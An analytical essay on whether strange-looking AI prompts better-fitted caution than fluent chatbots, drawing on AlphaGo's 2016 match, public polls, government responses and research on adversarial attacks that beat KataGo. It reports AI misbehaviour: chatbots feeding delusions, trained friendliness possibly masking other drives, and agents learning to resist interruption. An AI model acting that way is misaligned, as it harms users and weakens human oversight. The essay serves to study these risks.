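# Would visibly alien AI systems draw more appropriate caution than fluent chatbots?

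## The comparison, and what appropriate caution means

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, underlies most of today's AI. In May 2023 he left Google and warned in interviews that the technology could wipe out humanity. He said it was as if aliens had landed and people "haven't quite realised it yet because they speak very good English", as Lazarus reported in *The godfather of AI* (2023). Several writers on AI risk make a similar argument at greater length. They say that people relax around chatbots because chatbots sound like people, and that a visibly strange system would be treated more carefully. We can partly check this against the past decade, when the public, companies and governments reacted both to well-known AI systems that were strange and silent and to others that were fluent.

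Hinton still compares AI to aliens. "Now we're creating alien beings", he told the Guardian in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, his interviewer summarizes him as arguing that people should be as concerned as if a telescope had picked up an alien invasion fleet. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar comparison in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). If he announced that an alien species would arrive in five years, and that it might be nice and might cure cancer but would take control of the world away from humans, people "would be terrified", he said.

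Both pictures include a known threat as well as strangeness, though. The fleet is coming to invade, and Harari's aliens are assumed to take control, which would frighten people however the visitors looked or talked. A fair test of the claim about fluency needs aliens whose intentions nobody knows, which is closer to the situation with AI. Hinton's tiger cub is a better comparison. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the record of an interview that July, he likens present AI to a "very cute tiger cub" whose owner enjoys watching it play but had better worry about what happens when it grows up. The cub really is cute, but that doesn't indicate how dangerous it will become. The analogy is limited because people know how tiger cubs turn out, but nobody has seen what chatbots will develop into.

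### The argument from false reassurance

Without the animals and aliens, the argument runs in four steps:

1. When something produces fluent, responsive language, people infer a mind behind it and picture that mind as much like their own.
2. Among humans this works tolerably well, because speaker and listener share a biology and a way of growing up.
3. A chatbot learned to talk by a different process, so its words carry less information about what it will do.
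4. People draw the inference anyway, and their caution falls below what the hazard warrants.

*LLMorphism* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why fluency affects people this way. For most of history, almost everything that produced open-ended, meaningful language was human, so treating fluent language as a sign of a mind was a good rule of thumb. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect linguistic pareidolia, after the pareidolia that makes people see faces in clouds. Coherent sentences, the word "I" and expressions of feeling give the impression of someone who understands. The impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, had this effect on its users.

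The forum post *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* says more bluntly that people are hardwired to see personhood where there is none, and that AIs that try to seem "humanish" exploit this. Its concern is that researchers who spend a long time with the models come to overrate how meaningful the outputs are, though it describes its evidence as "n=1.5". This concern is also about bad judgement in general, and someone can find a chatbot's outputs profound without thinking the chatbot is safe.

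The third step depends on how developers make a chatbot. They start with a language model, a neural network that they train on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. It can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then tune it to converse. They collect judgements of which replies are better and use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make highly rated kinds of reply more frequent. The chatbot's courteous manner comes largely from this tuning.

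*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that a friendly manner trained in by developers is poor evidence of anything deeper. The piece is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the risk of extinction from AI. A model that plays a sea captain does not become one, and they see no reason why a model that plays a kind assistant should become kind. A commenter on the forum post *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models* makes the point with apologies. When a person says "I am sorry", the moods and feelings behind the words make them a somewhat hard-to-fake signal of how that person will behave, whereas a chatbot can produce the same sentence with nothing of the kind behind it.

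There is some evidence that chatbots do not always act in line with what they say. *If Anyone Builds It* collects reports of chatbots that fed users' delusions over long conversations, although the same models describe such behaviour as harmful when asked about it in the abstract. These reports are press stories and anecdotes, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it occurs.

The last step looks weakest. A mind like one's own is no reason to relax, since people lock their doors against other people. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory that humans detect agents too readily because overlooking a predator can be fatal, while fleeing from a wind-blown bush only wastes a little effort. On that theory, the sense that somebody is there begins as an alarm. Hinton's own change of mind fits this better than it fits his remark about good English, since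 he told Lazarus he was shocked by a language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

Hinton has also offered a different explanation for public calm. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he proposes to speculate about why people are not more scared of an AI takeover. He singles out the belief that language models are mere "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined to warn against reading understanding into fluent text, and the belief that AIs cannot have genuine desires. People who hold those beliefs are calm because they see too little mind in the chatbot, whereas people falsely reassured by its fluency see too much. Both explanations could be true of different people, but they call for opposite remedies. Redesigning a chatbot to seem less like a person might make those who see too much mind in it more cautious, but it might also confirm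 the opinion of those who see too little.

### Three senses of "alien"

Game-playing agents are the natural comparison because they do not converse with anyone. The agent receives the state of a board or screen, chooses an action, and eventually gets a numerical reward for results such as winning or raising the score. Over a very large number of games, reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to reward more frequent. The developer does not have to show the agent how a person would play, and has no reason to give it a pleasant manner.

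People can still see minds and goals in programs that use no language, although these programs do not give the impression of a cooperative speaker. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example that the practical way to predict a chess program is to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape.

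Whether such a system is alien depends on what "alien" means. In the discussion under the post on blatantly alien models, one participant distinguishes feeling alien, which is how odd a system seems in normal use, from being alien, which is the potential to act as no human ever would. The second idea can be split further into what a system does and how it works inside. A system can therefore be alien in its appearance, behaviour or inner workings and ordinary in the other two.

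A traditional chess program shows a familiar board and makes moves that may look bizarre, but its programmers can read every line of the code that picks them. An industrial robot looks like nothing in nature and repeats the same documented movement all day. A chatbot looks familiar and mostly behaves in familiar ways, but If Anyone Builds It lists exceptions, including conversations between language models that decay into gibberish and a version of Claude that, while playing Minecraft, kept walling other players into a small box in an attempt to protect them.

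Researchers and commentators disagree about how alien chatbots are on the inside. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a tangle of strange drives that usually coincide with helpfulness. One reply to the forum post denies that language models are highly alien, because brains and artificial networks both learn through many small local changes, and neuroscientists study deep learning to understand the brain. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment that gives this view modest support. Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed too. A human player would recognise a map of the board, but the experiment does not settle whether the model understands the game as a human does, and it is only weak evidence about a chatbot's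 motives, if it has any.

Visible alienness, which is supposed to make people careful, includes only the strangeness that an ordinary observer would notice in a system's looks, speech or actions. The system's inner workings stay hidden whether or not it seems alien. Strangeness, whether visible or internal, is also not the same as danger. For example, a weather model computes its forecasts in a way that no human forecaster could follow, but it poses no threat to anyone.

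### Amount, target and action

"More caution" is therefore too loose a standard, because a very frightened person can still be badly protected. Caution is appropriate when it matches the size of the real hazard, targets the right danger, and leads to measures that reduce that danger. The owner of the tiger cub can fail on any of these. An owner who thinks the cub is a large kitten has too little caution. One who dreads scratches and buys thick gloves has plenty of caution but directs it at the wrong danger. One who fears the full-grown tiger but never builds an enclosure has the right amount of caution and the right target, but is no safer. Appropriate caution doesn't require fear either, since an owner who builds the enclosure may not feel afraid.

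The right amount of caution depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, a figure that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls "not grounded on science". In Constantin's account, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a sound point about stakes, but it doesn't support the 10% figure, and Hinton himself described such numbers in 2025 as "just gut feelings". Judgments about how much caution is appropriate are therefore firmest for systems whose hazards people have since been able to observe. The right amount also depends on what a system can do. A program that can only place stones on a board warrants little caution however odd its play, so public calm about it doesn't show that people were too incautious.

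Target and action are easier to check, because people leave records of what they feared and what they did. In October 2026, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter about AI models that can hack. They want a new international organisation to decide how securely developers must contain such models and to keep a register of escapes. The letter names a specific danger and proposes a measure against it, but it remains a request until a government acts.

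For each case below, the questions are how cautious people became, which danger they had in mind, what they did about it, and whether all three fit the hazard.

### What a friendly voice is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much reassurance a friendly manner can justify. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that half of all chatbots are safe and half unsafe, and that 99% of the safe ones and 95% of the unsafe ones sound friendly by the time they reach the public. The two figures are so close because companies select for friendliness. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) describes current systems as "deliberately designed to mimic human behavior", and a company has commercial reasons to do this whether or not its model is safe underneath. A user now tries one of these chatbots and finds it friendly:

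chance that it is safe = (0.50 × 0.99) ÷ (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.495 ÷ 0.970 ≈ 51%

The user started out 50% sure that the chatbot was safe and should end up 51% sure. Someone who ends up 80% sure has been falsely reassured, even if the chatbot is safe.

The result depends on the selection for friendliness. Without it, if 90% of safe chatbots but only 30% of unsafe ones sounded friendly, the same experience would justify a rise to 75%. Everyday judgements of strangers probably work more like that, because most people find it hard to fake warmth for long. Talking to the same chatbot a thousand times doesn't help show whether it is safe. If its developers trained it to be friendly in ordinary conversation, we would expect the thousandth conversation to be friendly whether or not the chatbot was safe.

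An unfriendly encounter with a chatbot is much more informative than a friendly one. With the original figures, only 1% of safe chatbots and 5% of unsafe ones sound unfriendly, so a user who meets an unfriendly one, which happens three times in a hundred, should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 83%. Where training has made good behaviour nearly universal, it is therefore correct to give bad behaviour more weight than good. This partly answers a complaint that critics could fairly make about Yudkowsky and Soares, that they count every weird episode as evidence of alien drives and give little credit for long stretches of good behaviour. Good behaviour still deserves a small amount of credit, but how much depends on figures that nobody has measured.

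The same arithmetic weakens the case for relying on visible strangeness as a warning. Suppose that half of all game-playing agents are harmless and half harmful, and that 90% of the harmless ones and 95% of the harmful ones look strange in play. Seeing a strange one raises the chance of harm from 50% to 0.475 ÷ 0.925, which is again about 51%. An observer learns as little about harm from odd moves as a user learns about safety from a friendly voice. Training for a high score favours whatever moves win, and winning moves can look odd whether or not the system could hurt anybody. Strangeness could still help if it prompted people to run the tests that do separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Whether it would do so depends on how people react, which cannot be worked out from these percentages.

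## AlphaGo's victory in Seoul in 2016

In March 2016, the AI program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. They played Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround the most territory with their stones. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. The program could not speak, and expert players found some of its moves bizarre, so the match is an early example of how people react when a powerful AI system behaves strangely.

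Few people expected AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. It had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, but the experts in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* thought Lee might still win. Lee was even more confident, and admits in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that he expected "an easy victory" in a casual experiment.

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where almost all the commentators said no human would have put it (Dean, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, 2026). Commentators assumed that the program had malfunctioned (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2016). Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw the move, and added, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

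Eight years later, he was less admiring. "It felt like hitting tennis against a wall", he said in an interview covered in Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. The program had none of what Go players call game rhythm, and it played so well that it gave him "a sense of alienation".

The audience saw much less of this than Lee did. Founding Fuel's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Se-dol* describes two men at a table in a luxury hotel, one of whom merely followed instructions from the computer next to him. To anyone who did not play Go well, move 37 looked like any other move until the commentators called it strange. AlphaGo was therefore visibly alien to experts, while everyone else knew it was alien mostly because they were told.

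### Where the odd moves came from

To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network on the games of strong human players until it could predict their next move fairly well. DeepMind then had versions of the network play one another, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the choices that led to wins. As Dean points out, the only reward in Go comes at the end of the game, for winning or losing, so nothing at this stage rewarded the program for playing as people do. DeepMind also used games of self-play to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

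During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks with a search through possible continuations. The search gave each candidate move a score:

score = estimated chance of winning + bonus

The bonus was proportional to the probability that a strong human would play the move, divided by one plus the number of times the search had already examined it. At first the bonus steered the search towards moves that people would favour, but it shrank each time a move was examined, and the estimated chance of winning came to dominate. Human habit thus influenced which moves AlphaGo examined first but did not decide which it played. DeepMind's engineers later put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because it evaluated the positions that followed as good.

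AlphaGo's objective was a second source of odd play, because it rewarded winning regardless of the margin. Suppose one move gives an 80% chance of winning, usually by 20 points, and another gives an 85% chance, usually by half a point. AlphaGo would play the second. A human player cannot compute such percentages and tends to treat a big lead as insurance, so the second move may look timid or even pointless. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by half a point in the first game of their match in May 2017, according to The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy*.

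AlphaGo did all this with familiar methods. In an interview for *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Stuart Russell said that "from 10,000 feet" there was nothing radically new in AlphaGo. Searching through a tree of moves goes back to 1913, neural networks to the 1940s and reinforcement learning to the 1950s. In a documentary about the match that Dean quotes, one of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". The engineers could describe in outline how it had arrived at move 37, but they could not give the kind of reason that a Go teacher would give a pupil.

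### Fear of a program that could not talk

*Us vs. Them* (2017), a study presented at CHI, an academic conference on how people use computers, drew on interviews with 22 people about their experience of the match. The interviewees tacitly spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as though it were comparable to a human being, and feared it might become a threat to their existence. AlphaGo had no voice or face, but people still treated it as a character, as they did the moving triangles in Heider and Simmel's animation.

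The finding gives mixed support to the argument about false reassurance. It fits the prediction that a silent, strange system would worry people. But the interviewees seem to have feared AlphaGo partly as a rival person, so anthropomorphism accompanied their alarm instead of easing it. The study had only 22 participants and no comparison group that watched a talking program, so it cannot separate the effect of strangeness from that of anthropomorphism.

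The program's strangeness is also hard to separate from its strength. Lee lost four games that most people had expected him to win, in a game that many Koreans regard as an art, and losing them to a program with a classical style would have been just as public. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, attributes the shock to a machine's victory in an area that people had long thought beyond its reach. Kim (2017), in *알파고 사례 연구*, a Korean case study of AlphaGo, treats the match as an extended Turing test. In the original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being by conversation. On Kim's reading, a machine passes the extended test when people can no longer tell it from a member of their society, even if only in one narrow skill. On this view, AlphaGo unsettled people because it fitted so well into a human role.

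Scholars disagree about how alien AlphaGo seemed in press coverage. In *The technological drama of AI*, Minocher (2024) discusses the media scholar Paolo Bory's comparison of AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bory found that the chess match came across as a conflict with a humanlike player, and the Go match as fruitful cooperation with an "unhuman-like" one. If Bory is right, this is the opposite of what the argument from false reassurance predicts. Minocher is not convinced that the contrast is so clear, because much of the coverage still presented AlphaGo's match as man against machine.

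Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, probably because of differences in culture and in what Go means in each country. Newspapers in both countries were covering the same program and the same moves, so the caution an odd-looking system inspires must depend heavily on who reports on it.

Go players were the people best able to see how strange AlphaGo's play was. Around New Year 2017, an upgraded version played a long series of games online under the name Master. According to *wie stehst du zu nicht menschlichen intelligenzen*, a text from the Berlin theatre Hebbel am Ufer, one player felt that an "alien intelligence" had landed among them, and another said that the games were how he imagined games from far in the future. Minocher read more than 800 posts that Go players wrote on an online forum between 2016 and 2020, and describes how they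 worked out what AlphaGo meant for their game and helped create an alternative program, Leela Zero. Lee writes that players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and that Go became more popular in Korea after the match. This was a reasonable response to a program that could do no harm on a Go board, but it shows that even experts who notice alienness may respond with curiosity.

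Some observers were more sad than frightened. Véliz (2019), in *a sad victory*, writes that the result did not feel like a win for humanity, as curing a disease would. She suggests that this feeling may be "a kind of warning" that technology is worth having only if it improves people's lives. That worry is about what AI is for, and it could arise even if the program were perfectly controllable.

### The survey that found 36% afraid

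News reports in the same month covered a YouGov poll for the British Science Association, in which 36% of the British public said that AI posed a threat to the long-term survival of humanity. Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, presented the poll and the match together as the important AI news of one week. A reader could easily take the poll result as a reaction to the match.

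The survey was done too early to measure how AlphaGo's victory affected British opinion of AI. Business Insider India's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported the result on 11 March, when Lee had played only two of the five games in a match that ended on 15 March. The pollsters needed time to collect and process more than 2,000 replies, so most or all of the respondents must have answered before Lee lost a game. The survey therefore measures what the British thought about AI at about the time AlphaGo became famous.

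The rest of the poll, reported in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), suggests that people's caution was uneven. While 62% would not trust a robot to fly a commercial aircraft, 45% wanted robots to fly unmanned military ones. Sixty percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Giving robots or AI a personality was opposed by 46%, so many people disliked the idea of humanlike machines years before chatbots became common.

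Fear of AI began rising well before AlphaGo's victory in Seoul in 2016. In December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, a poll of Americans found that many young adults agreed, as the title of YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s* indicates. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid crowdworkers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI from 30 years of the New York Times, up to the middle of 2016. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. However, the whole collection contained only 231 mentions of this fear, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout.

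In 2016 YouGov also asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). A person can agree that AI is a threat when a pollster suggests it and still rank it far below other dangers, so the 5% figure is probably the better guide to how much people were thinking about AI. The 10-point rise came only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

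### What governments did

South Korea reacted within days. On 17 March President Park Geun-hye announced about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) for AI by 2020, though part of the money was already in the budget. The match also sped up work on a new research centre that was already in preparation, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*.

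South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls that one newspaper wrote of the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and that a Go correspondent reported a gloomy night on which many people drank. Yet Park called the country "ironically lucky", because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it "the importance of AI before it is too late". She evidently meant too late to compete. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes passages from the journal Nature that mention a spate of headlines about South Korea falling behind in a crucial industry. An anonymous professor of machine learning did object to the plan, but on the ground that too much of the money would go to companies and too little to universities.

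Maeng suggests how dread could turn into an investment programme so quickly. Politicians, experts and journalists linked the phrase "AlphaGo shock" to the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the World Economic Forum had promoted shortly before the match. Neither phrase had a fixed meaning, so people with different aims could use both to build support for AI. The fear was real but didn't point to a particular response, and those who already wanted more AI research had a proposal ready.

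Korea's response went beyond industrial policy. According to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, the science ministry also promised a broader strategy for an "Artificial Intelligence Information Society" later that year. It was to analyse how AI would change the economy and society, and to propose policies for both the problems and the opportunities. It was sensible to study automation and its social effects, but a plan for them would do little about AI systems that slip out of human control.

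Commentators often call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Ke Jie had lost to AlphaGo only two months earlier, so his defeat can hardly have started the plan. Lee's defeat, 16 months before the plan, could have played a part, but other governments were also preparing AI strategies by then. The Commons committee noted, for example, that the White House had started its own review in 2016. The timing is compatible with AlphaGo having added urgency to something China would have done anyway.

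China's handling of the second match, against Ke Jie, also fits poorly with the idea that leaders wanted to alarm the public, or even to draw much attention to the match. An article on the security blog Lawfare, as summarised by the American Go Association, discussed alleged Chinese censorship of the match and the Chinese military's interest in AI for future warfare. The plan promised laws and ethical standards, but its main purpose was to build more capable AI sooner, so if AlphaGo prompted the plan, it encouraged a race to develop AI.

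The best example of someone drawing a safety lesson from a strange move comes from Britain. The Commons committee opened an inquiry into AI in the month of the match, but it did so because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Donnelly (2016), who chaired the Royal Society's project on machine learning, told the committee that AlphaGo had helped draw attention to the field. In its report that October, the committee used move 37 to explain why opaque systems are a problem. AlphaGo could not provide an explanation for the move, and humans could not fully work one out. The committee wrote that this "does not matter" in a board game, but that similar methods would soon inform medical and financial decisions, where people would want reasons.

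The oddness of the move led non-experts to ask how anyone could check a system whose choices they did not understand, which is the effect that advocates of visible alienness hope for. The committee went on to discuss ways of verifying that AI systems work as intended, but its recommendations were modest. It thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules and proposed a standing commission to set out principles and advise on any regulation needed. In January 2017 the British Academy (2017) welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the soundest regulation, though the signal was not itself a safeguard.

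### Whether the caution fitted the hazard

AlphaGo itself warranted little caution because, as DeepMind told the Commons committee, it could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go". The match was more alarming as evidence of where AI was heading. Conn reports that most researchers had thought such a program was a decade away. AlphaGo succeeded with known techniques, which implied that those techniques were stronger than researchers had supposed. Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Conn that general AI might require fewer further breakthroughs than people had believed.

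Krakovna based her conclusion on how strong AlphaGo was and how ordinary its components were, not on move 37, so it would have been just as sound if the program had won with textbook moves. The match in Seoul also did not reveal the program's limits. Only later work showed that very strong Go programs can have weaknesses that no one sees in normal play.

Most of the caution that followed was about other problems. Researchers who did not expect AlphaGo's successors to destroy humanity soon still worried about jobs, and the Korean government worried about its industry. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, complained to Conn that stirring up fear about future AI distracted people from present problems such as bias, security and privacy. These issues were real, and the Korean study of AI's social effects and the British discussion of transparency addressed some of them. But the largest measure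 that can be tied closely to the match was money for building more AI, which does nothing to reduce the danger that people in *Us vs. Them* said they dreaded. If that danger was real, faster development may have increased it.

The Commons committee notes that in June 2016 DeepMind was reportedly developing a "kill switch" with academics at Oxford. If people keep interrupting a reinforcement learning agent in the middle of a task, it loses reward and may learn to prevent the interruptions. The researchers wanted an agent that people could stop repeatedly without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. That same month, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on how to engineer AI systems that operate safely and reliably.

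Both projects were aimed at a real danger, and a system trained the way AlphaGo was would be a natural subject for them. The match probably did not inspire them, because they became public within three months of it and interest in the subject was older. Cambridge, for instance, was already setting up a £10 million centre to study the risks of AI when Business Insider India reported on the British poll. Research on AI safety in 2016 came mainly from people who had been worried before the match. Lee has since asked for something closer to restraint. In the 2024 interview he said that the most important thing about AI was "speed control", with clear principles and standards, although he also described himself that month as quite optimistic.

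Go programs caused alarm as well as excitement and investment, and the best example is Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. In a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he traced his alarm about AI to a conference session at which a speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's Go champions. Kissinger came to fear that AI would reach its goals by reasoning that it could not explain, and that human societies were unprepared for the consequences. He asked the US government to consider a presidential commission on AI. So a machine that could not converse did alarm an influential man, and about something much larger than jobs or a lost board game. But he heard about it before the match in Seoul, from a person who explained how it worked, rather than by watching it play a strange move.

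## Hidden weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Go programs kept improving after Lee Sedol's defeat, and professionals began to learn from them. In the 2024 interview that Asia Business Daily covered, Lee said he had learned Go as an art in which two people create a masterpiece together, but learning it from AI felt like "looking at an answer sheet". He saw some benefits in this but regretted a good deal. Pupils don't normally check an answer sheet for mistakes. If professionals treat Go programs the same way, the programs' inhuman style has not made them doubt the answers.

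Game records suggest that professionals did change how they play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) focus on "strategic tension", roughly how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Today's professionals leave more fights open at once, which brings their play closer to that of the programs. AlphaGo can't fully explain the change, since the rise began years before it existed, around the time earlier Go programs were getting stronger.

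The study's method also indicates how much authority the programs now have. To measure the tension in a position, the researchers needed to know who would probably end up controlling each point. They took these estimates from KataGo, a free Go program that they call an "evaluative oracle", and checked them against those of another program, Leela Zero. This is sensible for ordinary professional games, but both programs share a serious blind spot.

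### A poor player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an opponent by a similar method, but had it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games, so that it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the opponent searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random settings and practised on early, weak versions of KataGo, and the researchers moved it on to stronger versions as it began to win.

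The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this repaired version. The second opponent used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and it exploited a much deeper weakness. KataGo gets stronger the more search steps it takes before each move, so the researchers could test the new opponent at several levels of strength, with the ban on early passing switched off:

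| KataGo's search steps per move | KataGo's approximate strength | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | A top-100 European player | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | Well above the best humans | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | Far above the best humans | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | Far above the best humans | 72% of 50 games |

More search helped KataGo, but a search of 10 million steps takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Its opponent can beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but is otherwise bad at Go. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked roughly as a beginner in more than 2,300 games on a public server.

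### What KataGo misjudges

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. Here is a very small board, with B for black stones and W for white:

```
.  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  W
W  B  .  B  W
W  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  .
```

The eight black stones form a ring, and their only liberty is the point in the middle. White can capture all eight by playing there. A human sees this by going round the ring once and counting the empty points beside it.

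In the games against KataGo, the ring is bigger and encloses a few of the opponent's stones instead of an empty point. The opponent begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, forming the ring, and the opponent then slowly closes a second ring around the first. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, this took more than 100 moves, and until quite late KataGo could have rescued its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of the games that KataGo lost this way, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

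Nobody has fully explained the mistake. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network judges whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails on large groups. For example, such a procedure might add up liberties from stone to stone without detecting that it has returned to its starting point. On the small board, it could then count the middle point twice and treat the ring as safe for another turn. The researchers have not shown that KataGo makes this error, and it would probably cope with a board this small, because the opponent won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. Such rings are also rare in normal play, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them in training.

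People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, is an amateur one level below the top amateur ranking, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the American Go Association. He studied the games of a KataGo-based program, then the strongest on a popular Go server, and beat it in 14 of 15 games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* notes that he had no further computer help while playing. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anybody. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

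### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such an attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version trained this way won all 50 games against the original opponent while taking only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new version. It learned to build its rings slightly differently and won 47% of games when KataGo took 4,096 steps per move.

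Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which still seems to have the newest published results. One defence was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. A newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps per move.

The researchers also ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the improved defender. The final defender nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it when the defender used 65,536 search steps. Another attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The repeated training made KataGo harder to exploit, especially when it searched deeply, but attackers could still beat it.

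The last defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but an attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

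A human who learns about the trick can guard against all its variants, whereas the programs mostly learned to stop the versions they had seen. Tseng and colleagues conclude that better average play and simple defences will not by themselves make AI systems reliable against attack. Go is only one game, but defences should have had a good chance of working there, because an attacker can only place stones or pass.

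### Confidence that came from winning

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. KataGo's users all knew that it was not human, but this did not lead them to the weaknesses. The researchers found them by training a program to look for ways to beat KataGo.

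A long winning record is weak evidence that a program has no such flaw. If a fatal ring turned up in one of every 100,000 ordinary games (an invented figure), a program with the flaw would have about a 99% chance of playing 1,000 games without meeting one. Players who watched those games would be right to conclude that the program was extremely strong, but they would have learned almost nothing about how it responds when an opponent builds a ring deliberately.

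Strange play may even have increased players' confidence in the programs. The commentators who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a malfunction were wrong. After enough experiences like that, a sensible player assumes there is a good reason for a strong program's odd move.

A match in July 2026 suggests that top players do think this way. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. According to a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), human players can be almost certain that an AI has a follow-up ready when it starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone. This affects their nerves and choice of strategy, so strong players try to avoid fights and protect their head start.

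When KataGo leaves a group alone, its opponent is usually wise to assume it has a follow-up. But KataGo also leaves a group alone when it is about to lose a ring of stones, and then it has no follow-up. The same behaviour can come from deep calculation or from a blind spot, and an observer cannot tell which from its strangeness.

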